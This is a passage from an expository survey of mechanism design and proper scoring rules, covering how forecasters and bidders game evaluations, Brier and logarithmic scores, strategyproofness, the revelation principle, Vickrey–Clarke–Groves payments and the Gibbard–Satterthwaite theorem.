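# Scoring Rules and Mechanisms That Resist Gaming by the Agents They Evaluate

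## How evaluations are gamed and what resistance means

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts with a goal and studies which rules would lead self-interested people to achieve it, given what they want and privately know. Contract theory studies a similar question about pay. Both matter wherever someone scores or pays people, firms or machines on a measure, because anyone who gains from a good score has a reason to get it in the easiest way, which may not involve doing good work. The economist Leonid Hurwicz described mechanisms as systems of messages in 1960 and added incentive compatibility in 1972, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize.

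The *designer* chooses the rule and commits to it. The *agent* is the person, firm or machine being evaluated. An agent's *type* is what it privately knows, such as its belief, ability, cost or preference, and its *report* is what it tells the designer, true or not. A *payment rule* turns reports, and often later events, into money or points. *Gaming* is any action that raises an agent's score or pay without improving what the designer wants to measure or obtain. A rule is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice, though "best" has several definitions.

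Paying a forecaster more for confidence in the right direction can encourage exaggeration, even though it seems fair. Suppose a designer asks for the probability q of an event, then pays q dollars if the event happens and 1 − q dollars if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, the expected payment is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This increases with q, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1, which earns 80 cents on average, compared with 68 cents for honestly reporting 0.8.

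For a general belief p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, a straight line in the report q. The best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. Only a forecaster whose belief is exactly one half has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Forecasters with beliefs of 51 percent and 99 percent therefore both report 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, note that machine-learning researchers use this rule in penalty form, under the names mean probability rate and mean absolute error. Under proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, the expected payment is instead a curve that peaks when the forecaster reports the true belief.

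### The forms gaming takes

Real forecasters also misreport for reasons other than the shape of the payment rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a forecaster in the top one percent of CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site, on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. It made sense to lean towards yes whatever the evidence, because a yes would bring many points soon, while a no could arrive only years later, when the forecaster expected not to care about points any more.

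An agent can also game an evaluation without lying, by shifting its effort to what the designer measures. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on a mathematics test can spend less time on history and more on test practice. Myerson (2007) distinguishes this kind of problem from lying in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. Hidden information creates *adverse selection*, where the designer must make honesty worthwhile, while hidden action creates *moral hazard*, where the designer must do the same for good conduct. A rule that addresses one of these problems can fail to address the other.

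Faked performance corrupts the measurement. In April 2026 users of the betting platform Polymarket won money on two unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, recorded by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, CNN). Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint for tampering, and NPR (2026) found amateur weather watchers debating whether someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The investigation was still open at that point. Agents sometimes have reason to conceal what they can do instead. A factory that beats its target this year may face a higher one next year, so its manager holds back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

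Heating a thermometer changes only the reading, but an agent with more power can change the event being measured. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an October 2025 earnings call by reading out a list of words on which bettors had staked $84,000. He did say the words, so checking the transcript could not have revealed a problem. A speaker who had placed a bet could do the same for money. Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that when a prediction shifts the probability it describes, a proper score can reward the expert for shifting it.

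An agent can also game an evaluation by posing as several agents. One bidder can enter an online auction under several e-mail addresses, and some auctions in which a bidder with a single identity gains nothing by lying still reward bidders for using more than one. In a forecasting contest with one prize, a person with two accounts can submit opposite extreme forecasts and collect the prize if either wins.

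Agents can also collude, sometimes without meeting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Robert Wilson's 1979 analysis of auctions in which bidders divide up a good and all pay the same price per unit. Each bidder bids aggressively for any quantity below its expected share, which makes it costly for the others to take more than theirs, and the price can stay very low. Klemperer, whom the Academy also cites, blames this kind of implicit collusion for trouble in the British electricity market.

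### Grades of guarantee

Most guarantees in the literature concern false reports, and they vary in strength. The strongest of the common ones is *strategyproofness*, which means that no agent can do better than tell the truth, whatever its type and whatever the other agents report. Formally, if an agent's true type is v, then u(v, r) ≥ u(b, r) for every alternative report b and every combination r of the others' reports, where u is the agent's payoff given its true type.

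*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2011) gives good reasons for wanting strategyproofness. Agents don't need to work out what others believe or will do, those who aren't sophisticated enough to game the mechanism aren't disadvantaged, and the designer collects data on true preferences. But a mechanism loses this property if even one agent can gain slightly by misreporting in one configuration of preferences. And by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more alternatives, with no limit on voters' preferences, is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

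A weaker requirement is that honesty be a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. This means that each agent does best on average by telling the truth, given its beliefs about the others' types, if the others also tell the truth. This requirement is easier to meet but less robust, because it depends on the agents' beliefs and on each agent expecting the others to be honest.

Approximate guarantees let agents gain by lying, but only a little. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, put every agent's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and call a rule ε-approximately strategyproof if no misreport raises expected utility by more than ε. ε is therefore a fraction of the largest possible gain, which is getting one's first choice instead of one's last. Designers hope that people will not bother to work out a lie for so small a gain, but that is a psychological claim and needs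 its own evidence. Sometimes no stricter guarantee is possible. In the traffic scheme of *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026), vehicles report their preferred times in rounded slots, and a vehicle near the edge of a slot can always gain by reporting the next one.

Azevedo and Budish propose a different relaxation, which requires honesty to be best only in the limit of a very large market, for an agent who takes the overall pattern of other people's reports as given, whatever that pattern is. This requirement rules out lies that need only common knowledge, such as which schools are popular, but allows lies that work only if one agent can change the result.

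All of these definitions concern misreports by a single agent. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no set of agents can misreport together and leave every member strictly better off. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) defends the requirement that every member gain, because then no member has a reason to refuse to take part. A stricter version also rules out joint misreports that help some members and hurt none. Even the weaker version can be very hard to satisfy. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) studies rules that merge the intervals preferred by several people into one, and proves that with two or more people no such rule is efficient, treats everyone alike and is group strategyproof.

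### The revelation principle

The number of possible rules is unlimited, because agents might bid in rounds, haggle, or send messages in code. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, which ask each agent for its type. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t). Now consider a new mechanism in which agents report their types, and a report of t′ is treated as the message m(t′) would have been in the old one. If an agent of type t could gain by reporting t′, that agent could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

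One example is an auction in which the higher of two bids wins and the winner pays its own bid. The bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one bidder always bids half its value, a bid of b from the other, whose value is v, wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average. This is largest at b = v/2, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. In a direct version, the auctioneer asks bidders for their true values, halves the numbers they report, and runs the same auction.

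Honesty is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be others. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade if the bid exceeds the asking price. According to the Academy's survey, this auction has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best attainable result to no gains from trade. An agent who expects the others to play a bad equilibrium has no reason to be the only one to deviate.

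The principle also doesn't guarantee that the designer's goal is achievable, and it is often used to prove that it isn't. In an example of Myerson's, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each party knows only their own. A mediator proposes a trade whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, with the price at the midpoint of the two reports. A seller with value $0 who reports it truthfully sells for $10 or $50 and expects $30 on average. By claiming $80, the same seller would sell for $90 half the time and expect $45, so the plan rewards lying.

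Myerson then finds the honest plan that loses the fewest trades. When only one side is a reluctant trader (a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20), the mediator sets the price at that trader's value and allows the trade with probability 5/6. The eager seller now expects $33.33 whether honest or bluffing. The one-in-six risk of no deal removes the gain from bluffing, but it also prevents a worthwhile trade in one case out of twelve overall. By the revelation principle, an honest mechanism can reproduce the results of any other, so no bargaining procedure can lose fewer trades while leaving both sides free to walk away.

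### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee of this kind depends on both the rule and a set of assumptions. The designer has to know the general form of the agents' preferences, but not necessarily the details. For instance, many results for auctions and public projects assume that an agent's payoff is the value it places on the outcome, plus any money it receives or minus any money it pays, so its wealth does not affect how much it values the outcome.

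Risk-neutrality, caring about the expected payment and not its spread, is perhaps the assumption most likely to fail with people. Under the linear payment rule, a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 and no other wealth would report about 0.94 if their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If it grows with the logarithm, their best report is exactly 0.8, so a rule that is bad for risk-neutral agents elicits an honest report. Caution can also have the opposite effect, making a rule that works for risk-neutral agents fail.

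The agent should also have no outside stake in what follows from its report. This condition is hard for experts to meet. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee that wants to know how likely each candidate is to accept an offer. The people best placed to predict this often have a favourite candidate, and a modest payment for accuracy may not outweigh that preference.

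A strategyproof rule can still fail when participants make side deals. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and no bidder gains by lying alone. Suppose two bidders value the object at 100 and 90. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 90. If the second agrees to bid zero, the first pays nothing and can share the 90 it saves with the second. The usual definition of group strategyproofness does not count this as a violation because it considers only misreports, not payments between bidders, and without a payment the second bidder gains nothing by helping.

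The designer must follow the rule and keep agents' reports confidential. Myerson's mediator hears each trader separately. If an eager seller learned that the buyer had just admitted to a value of $100, claiming a value of $80 would bring the seller an expected $66.67, compared with $50 for honesty. Agents often cannot check whether the designer is following the rule or keeping reports confidential. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) considers participants who can submit trial bids to an auction but cannot see inside it. With n bidders and two possible bids each, finding a single hidden violation of incentive compatibility takes on the order of 2ⁿ trials, which is more than a billion for thirty bidders. Distinguishing an incentive-compatible allocation rule from one that is far from incentive-compatible takes far fewer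 trials, roughly n divided by the tolerated distance.

Finally, agents have to understand the rule, or at least believe good advice about it. When the Wharton business school introduced a new system for allocating courses, it used several pages of its training slides to tell students not to strategise. Azevedo and Budish quote the argument that students cannot move the prices because "you are only one of 1600 students". An agent who doubts this may lie and end up worse off, and the lie still distorts the designer's data even though it was a mistake.

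Evidence about resistance to gaming comes from theorems, laboratory and field experiments, and records of systems in use. A theorem covers every possible lie within its model, including those nobody has thought of, but it cannot establish that real agents fit the model. In a laboratory, the experimenter can control or screen for some of what the theorem assumes. Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, first selected subjects whose choices fitted risk-neutrality over the sums at stake, then tested whether they reported strategically under an improper rule. However, laboratory stakes are small and the task is unfamiliar. A field experiment randomly assigns rules to people with something real to win or lose, so it can show what a change of rule causes, but their true types usually stay hidden, which makes lies hard to tell from honest reports. Records of systems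 in use cover experienced agents over long periods and reveal tricks that no experimenter would have thought to test, such as the airport thermometer. But they seldom offer a clean comparison, and they omit gaming that went unnoticed.

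## Theorems on scoring forecasts against outcomes

Scoring a weather forecaster is harder than checking whether it rained. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century. He observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather. They may then announce something other than what they expect, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system".

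Brier's remedy applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible class of weather (rain and no rain, for example). For each class, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the class occurred, 0 if it did not) from that probability and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all the forecasts. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong class every time. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Giving rain a 30 percent chance every time would have scored 0.42, and 20 percent every time 0.44. Predicting no rain, the more common outcome, with certainty every time would have scored 0.60. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

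With two classes, this formula counts the same error twice, so later authors usually halve it. The US National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version by 1988, when *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* was published.

### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

To turn the halved score into a payment, subtract it from one dollar. A forecaster who reports the probability q then receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected payment is

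p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so an honest report is the unique best choice. With a belief of 0.8, on average an honest report earns 84 cents, a report of 0.7 earns 83 cents, and a report of 1 earns 80 cents. Under the linear rule, the best report was 1.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the other classic score, the logarithmic score, to Good, who proposed it in 1952. It is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is again highest at the truthful report, q = p.

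The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most on rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes that a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing but reports 0.1 percent. Under the quadratic rule, this misreport lowers the expected score by less than a hundredth as much as reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.8. Under the logarithmic rule, it lowers the expected score by more than half as much. A designer who cares about the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 therefore has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. However, that rule gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who reports 0 for an event that then happens, and no designer can enforce an infinite penalty.

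### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 described the whole family of proper scores. Savage called his own version "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one. For a yes-or-no event, leaving aside some degenerate scores with infinite payments, a score is proper exactly when there is a convex function G such that

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

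Here S(q, 1) is the payment for a report of q if the event happens, S(q, 0) is the payment if it does not, and G′(q) is the slope of G at q. If G has a kink at q, G′(q) can be the slope of any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. The score is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, which means that its curve has no straight stretches.

In a graph of the formulas, the horizontal axis shows beliefs from 0 to 1, the vertical axis shows dollars, and G is a curve that sags between its ends. A report of q selects the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent's height at the right edge is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the payment if it does not. A forecaster with belief p assigns probability p to the first payment and 1 − p to the second, so the expected payment from reporting q is the height of that tangent at p.

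For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p². The tangent at p = 0.8 rises from 0.36 at p = 0 to 0.96 at p = 1 and touches the curve at a height of 0.84. The tangent at p = 0.7 rises from 0.51 to 0.91, and its height at p = 0.8 is 0.83, which is 0.01 below the curve.

Honesty is optimal because a tangent to a convex curve never lies above it. Convexity means that the straight line joining two points of the curve never lies below the curve between them. So if we move a fraction λ of the way from q to p, the curve rises by at most λ times the total rise G(p) − G(q). Dividing both the rise and this bound by λ and letting λ shrink to zero gives G′(q)(p − q) ≤ G(p) − G(q), where G′(q) is the slope at q. Rearranging gives G(q) + G′(q)(p − q) ≤ G(p). The left side is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q, and the right side is the score an honest forecaster expects.

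Conversely, any proper score defines a convex curve. For each possible report, the expected payment is a straight line in the forecaster's belief, and the best report at any belief is the one whose line is highest there. The highest of a collection of straight lines is a convex curve, and since honesty is optimal, the line for report q must touch this curve at q. The linear rule fails this test. Its highest lines, for reports of 0 and 1, form a V, and the line for a report of 0.8 is below the V at the belief 0.8.

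Gneiting and Raftery derive the logarithmic score from the function p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of the entropy. Its tangents become vertical at p = 0 and p = 1, which is why the score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned probability zero to the actual outcome. Waggoner found in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) that the literature had paid too little attention to these vertical tangents. He proved that, for any finite number of outcomes, every convex function on the full set of probabilities yields a proper score, even when some penalties are infinite.

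The designer therefore has a huge range of proper scoring rules to choose from, but propriety alone is a weak reason to choose one. Even a constant payment is proper, since a flat line is convex, and it gives forecasters no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

### Small lies cost little

Under the quadratic rule, a misreport lowers the forecaster's expected payment by the square of its size. If the maximum payment is one dollar, misreporting by ten percentage points loses one cent on average, and misreporting by one point loses a hundredth of a cent. Switching to a rule based on another smooth curve G does not help much, because the expected loss from a small misreport is still about ½G″(p)(q − p)², where p is the forecaster's belief, q is the report, and G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The designer can multiply every payment by a hundred, but must then fund the larger payments.

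This matters as soon as the forecaster has any other motive. Suppose the forecaster gains one cent from outside for every ten points added to the report. With a belief of 0.8, the best report is then 0.85, which lowers the expected score by a quarter of a cent but brings in half a cent. Experts with a stake in a decision, such as members of the hiring committee who have a favourite candidate, have far stronger motives. Even boredom could be enough, since a forecaster who rounds 0.83 to 0.8 loses almost nothing.

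A 1989 result of Schervish's, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps explain why the losses are so small. It can be stated in terms of a crowd of people who use the forecast to decide whether to take a precaution. A person with cutoff c loses c by taking it needlessly and 1 − c by failing to take it when the event comes, and so takes it only if the probability is above c. Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event equals a fixed amount minus the crowd's total loss, with some weight on each cutoff. The quadratic score weights all cutoffs equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 misleads only the people with cutoffs between those numbers, for whom acting and not acting were almost equally good anyway. If the designer has a particular decision in mind, it makes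 sense to put the weight near that decision's cutoff.

### Risk aversion and payment in chances

All of this assumes that forecasters care only about the average payment. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and reports that honestly gets 96 cents if it happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 instead would pay 91 or 51 cents, which lowers the average payment by one cent but narrows the gap between the two payments from 60 cents to 40. A cautious person may well accept that trade. The best report is about 0.74 for someone who has no other wealth and whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment.

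Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that if a score for yes-or-no events is smooth and treats the two outcomes alike, risk-averse forecasters report a probability between one half and their true belief. Greater risk aversion pushes the report closer to one half. For the logarithmic score, they show that if forecasters have constant risk aversion α and the designer multiplies the score by b, the odds they report are the odds they believe raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). With αb = 1, they report the square root of the odds they believe, so a belief of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes a report of 0.67, or 2 to 1. With αb = 0.1, the report is 0.78. Lowering the stakes brings the report closer to the belief, but it also reduces the reward for thinking about the question.

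With three or more outcomes, the distortion is harder to correct. An expert with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 might report about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The first number rises from below one third to above it, so the designer cannot recover the expert's beliefs by assuming that every report has moved towards equal probabilities. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that a designer who treats such reports as true beliefs can even rank a worse gamble above one that is better by any reasonable standard.

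If the designer knew exactly how a forecaster valued money, it could adjust the payments to cancel the effect, but it usually doesn't know. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid the problem by rewarding the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster reports q. After observing the outcome, the designer computes the loss, which is (1 − q)² if the event happened and q² if it did not. The designer then draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the loss is below that number, the forecaster wins the prize, and otherwise receives a smaller prize or nothing.

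The chance of winning is one minus the loss, so a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 wins with probability 0.84 after an honest report and 0.83 after reporting 0.7. Let u(A) be the forecaster's satisfaction with the prize and u(B) their satisfaction with the lesser payment. Because these are the only two possible payments, expected satisfaction is u(B) plus the chance of winning times u(A) − u(B). As long as the forecaster prefers the prize, their best report is therefore the one that makes winning most likely, whatever their attitude to risk.

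The idea has several sources. Roth and Malouf paid experimental subjects in lottery tickets in 1979, and Allen published a randomized rule for a single event in 1987. Hossain and Okui generalized the method to other loss functions, and their published paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), includes cases in which the agent does not maximize expected utility. The loss must never exceed the largest number the designer might draw, which is automatic for probabilities but requires extra assumptions for quantities without an upper limit. As its inventors acknowledge, the rule does not correct the incentives of a forecaster with an outside stake in the event. Misstating a probability by ten percentage points still lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point. Experiments are needed to test whether people respond to chances of a prize as the theory requires.

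### Scores that pay for effort

A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs honestly, but forming a good belief often takes work, and a forecaster can honestly report a lazy guess. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, suggest choosing the curve G so that the forecaster's expected payment equals the value of the forecast to the designer. Experts would then do the work only when that value exceeds their own cost. They prove that this is possible for many standard families of beliefs, though the designer pays out the forecast's full value unless it can also charge a fee.

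After finding that classical scores failed to motivate students who grade each other's homework, Li, Hartline and colleagues studied how to reward effort on a fixed budget (*Optimization of Scoring Rules*, 2020). In their model, the budget limits every payment to between 0 and 1, and the forecaster either makes an effort or doesn't. The designer wants the largest possible difference between the expected payments in the two cases. This difference is the average height of the curve G over the beliefs that effort might produce, minus its height at the *prior*, the belief before any effort. The designer therefore wants a curve that is low at the prior and rises as steeply as the budget allows on both sides. Li and colleagues proved that the best curve is a V with its point at the prior mean.

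When the prior is one half, the V-shaped rule pays a dollar if the report was on the correct side of one half. Suppose that studying the question will move the forecaster's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. The forecaster expects 50 cents without studying and 80 cents after studying, so studying is worth 30 cents. Under the quadratic rule, studying raises the expected payment from 75 cents to 84, a gain of 9 cents. A forecaster whose effort costs 20 cents would therefore study under the V-shaped rule but not under the quadratic rule.

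Li and colleagues proved that where the best rule creates an incentive of c, the quadratic rule creates at least c². This example meets that minimum exactly, since 0.09 is the square of 0.3. The quadratic rule does relatively worse as the information gets weaker. If studying moves the belief only to 0.51 or 0.49, it is worth one cent under the V and a hundredth of a cent under the quadratic rule.

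However, because the sides of the V are straight, a forecaster who believes 0.51 loses nothing by reporting 0.99. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score restores a strict preference for honesty while reducing effort very little, but the resulting penalty for lying is also very small. A designer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between rewarding effort and rewarding precision.

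The V-shaped rule also requires the designer to know or estimate the prior mean. If the estimate is off by ε, the rule's incentive falls by at most 3ε. Li and colleagues proved that no bounded rule can guarantee an incentive above 32c² when the designer knows nothing about the prior. The quadratic rule is therefore within a factor of 32 of the best available guarantee, which makes it a fairly good choice in that case, though it can be a poor one when the designer knows the prior mean.

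Many evaluations ask several questions at once. A student who reviews a classmate's proof may have to say whether it meets each of ten criteria, and reading the proof once informs all ten answers. Suppose that each criterion is equally likely to be met or not, and that reading the proof settles any one of them with probability 1/10, independently of the others. If the student's score is the average of ten V-shaped scores, one for each answer, reading raises the expected score by 0.05. If the score instead depends only on the answer where the student expects to do best, reading raises it by about 0.33, because reading will probably settle at least one criterion. Scoring only the best answer is optimal when the possible beliefs are spread symmetrically around the prior, and otherwise it achieves at least an eighth of the optimum. Averaging separate scores can fall short of the optimum by a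 factor that grows in proportion to the number of questions.

When each task needs its own effort, a student can work on some and skip the rest. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for yes-or-no tasks where effort costs c and reveals the answer with probability p. Motivating effort on one task takes a budget of at least 2c/p. The rule with this budget pays all of it for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and half for admitting ignorance, which is also what a blind guess earns on average. For many tasks, finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, but one of two simple rules always comes within a constant factor of it. The first adds up the scores for the separate tasks and cuts off the total at the limits of the budget. The second pays the full budget for reaching a set number of correct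 answers and nothing if any answer is wrong. Under the second rule, a student who admits to being k answers short receives 1/2ᵏ of the budget, which matches the chance of guessing all k correctly.

The proven factor of 1,091 is too large to serve as a forecast of how well these rules would do in a classroom. More encouragingly, they also show that with eleven times the budget, the rule that adds up scores achieves at least as much as a designer who could watch the students work.

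The results above don't explain why the quadratic and logarithmic scores are so popular, but *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) gives conditions under which each is the best choice. The paper limits the expected payment to an honest forecaster instead of each payment, so the logarithmic score can qualify despite its unlimited penalties. If the designer knows exactly what the forecaster could learn, the optimal curve is again a V. Suppose instead that the forecaster can keep collecting evidence, with each new piece moving the belief only slightly, and that the designer wants to make even the least rewarding piece worth collecting. The value of one more piece is then about half the variance of the change in belief, times the second derivative of the curve at the current belief.

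The best smooth curve depends on where beliefs move most. If the designer knows only a minimum variance that is the same at every belief, the curve should bend equally everywhere, which gives the quadratic score. Suppose instead that the forecaster tosses a coin to learn its bias, having started with every bias equally likely. After n tosses, if the current belief is x, the next change in belief has variance x(1 − x)/(n + 3)². Beliefs near 0 or 1 hardly move, so the curve must bend more sharply there to keep the forecaster tossing. The required bend is proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), which gives the logarithmic score. These results hold in the limit of large amounts of evidence and compare only smooth curves.

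### What a score can elicit

Often the designer wants a single number about an uncertain quantity, such as next year's sales. A penalty equal to the squared difference between report and outcome elicits the mean, because the mean minimizes the expected squared error. A penalty equal to the absolute difference elicits the median. If there are only a few possible outcomes, paying a prize for naming the one that occurs elicits the most likely outcome. Hossain and Okui's lottery also works with the first two penalties if their size is suitably limited.

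No score can elicit the variance in this way. A report's expected score is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the probability distribution. A report that is best under two distributions must therefore also be best under any mixture of them. If one forecaster is certain that sales will be 0 and another is certain that they will be 10, both should report a variance of 0. A third forecaster, who thinks the two figures equally likely, faces an even mixture of those distributions, so a report of 0 must be among the best for this forecaster too, even though the variance of the mixture is 25. The mean does not have this problem, since mixing two distributions with the same mean leaves the mean unchanged.

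Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, fails for the same reason. It is the average loss in the worst cases, say the worst tenth. A guaranteed loss of $100 has an expected shortfall of $100. So does a 5 percent chance of losing $200 with no loss otherwise, because half of the worst tenth of cases are $200 losses and half are zeros. In an even mixture of the two, the worst tenth is one quarter $200 losses and three quarters $100 losses, so the expected shortfall is $125.

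A designer can elicit the variance or the expected shortfall by asking for more than one number. The variance equals the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, and squared penalties can elicit both means. Some scores elicit expected shortfall jointly with the cutoff at which the worst tenth begins. The designer can also ask for the whole distribution and calculate any quantity from it. One suitable score, which Fang and colleagues trace to Matheson and Winkler in 1976, treats the forecast as an answer to every question of the form "will sales be at most y?" and adds up the Brier penalties over all values of y.

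## Theorems on rules that no single agent can manipulate

A scoring rule can reward honest forecasts because the designer eventually observes the outcome. But nobody can observe what a bidder is willing to pay, or which candidate a voter really prefers. Rules for these cases limit what an agent can change by lying. The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Shengwu Li (2024) writes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that stamp sellers used such auctions as early as 1893.

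### Vickrey's auction and the payments that generalize it

Suppose a bidder values a painting at $70 and two rivals bid $50 and $30. If the bidder honestly bids $70, they win and pay the second-highest bid, $50, for a gain of $20. Bidding $55 or $500 would give the same result, while bidding below $50 would lose the auction and the $20 gain. If the rivals instead bid $90 and $30, an honest bidder loses and gains nothing. To win, they would have to bid more than $90 and pay $90 for a painting they value at $70.

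Let v be the bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. Winning is worth v − m and losing is worth 0, and the bid affects only whether the bidder wins. The bidder therefore wants to win when v is above m and lose when v is below it, and a bid of v achieves both. The bidder has to know v, but beliefs about rivals and attitude to risk don't matter, because the argument uses no probabilities.

The $50 price is also what the winner's presence costs the others, since the second bidder would otherwise have had the painting, which was worth $50 to them. Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973 extended this idea to decisions of any kind, and the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each agent j reports a value uⱼ(x) for every possible decision x, and the designer chooses the decision x* with the highest total. Agent i then pays

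tᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without agent i, and the second is what they get with it. The agent's payoff is its own value for x* plus the others' reported values for x*, minus the first term, which it cannot influence. It therefore wants the decision with the highest total of its true value and the others' reports. If it reports honestly, the designer chooses that decision.

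For example, suppose a university can build a laboratory, worth 50 to the physics department, or a library, worth 30 to history and 10 to law. The laboratory wins by 50 to 40, and physics pays 40. History could get the library by claiming a value above 40, but it would then pay 40 for a library worth 30 to it.

The payments rarely add up to zero. If the university returned the 40 in shares that depended on the reports, it would change the departments' incentives. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) calls the mechanism "extravagant" because of these surpluses. In bilateral trade, the designer has to put money in instead. When a seller with a value of $0 meets a buyer with a value of $100, the buyer pays nothing and the designer pays the seller $100. The mechanism would therefore recover the trades lost in Myerson's bargaining example, but only with a subsidy. It can also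 require heavy computation. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) points out that, to find each agent's payment, the designer must solve the whole problem again without that agent.

### Voting without payments

Voters usually cannot pay for the outcomes they want, and without payments strategyproof rules are much harder to design. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, covers voting rules that accept any ranking of the alternatives, always pick exactly one winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

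Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes help a preferred candidate win by submitting a false ranking. With four candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Two voters prefer the candidates in the order A, B, C, D, and a third prefers them in the order B, A, C, D. If all three vote honestly, A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third voter instead submits B, C, D, A, then A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7.

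The case of two voters and three alternatives shows why a dictator arises. Once Ann has submitted her ranking, Bob has a menu of alternatives he can still elect. A strategyproof rule must elect his favourite alternative on that menu. Strategyproofness also implies that the menu depends only on Ann's first choice and includes it, and that any alternative both voters rank first wins.

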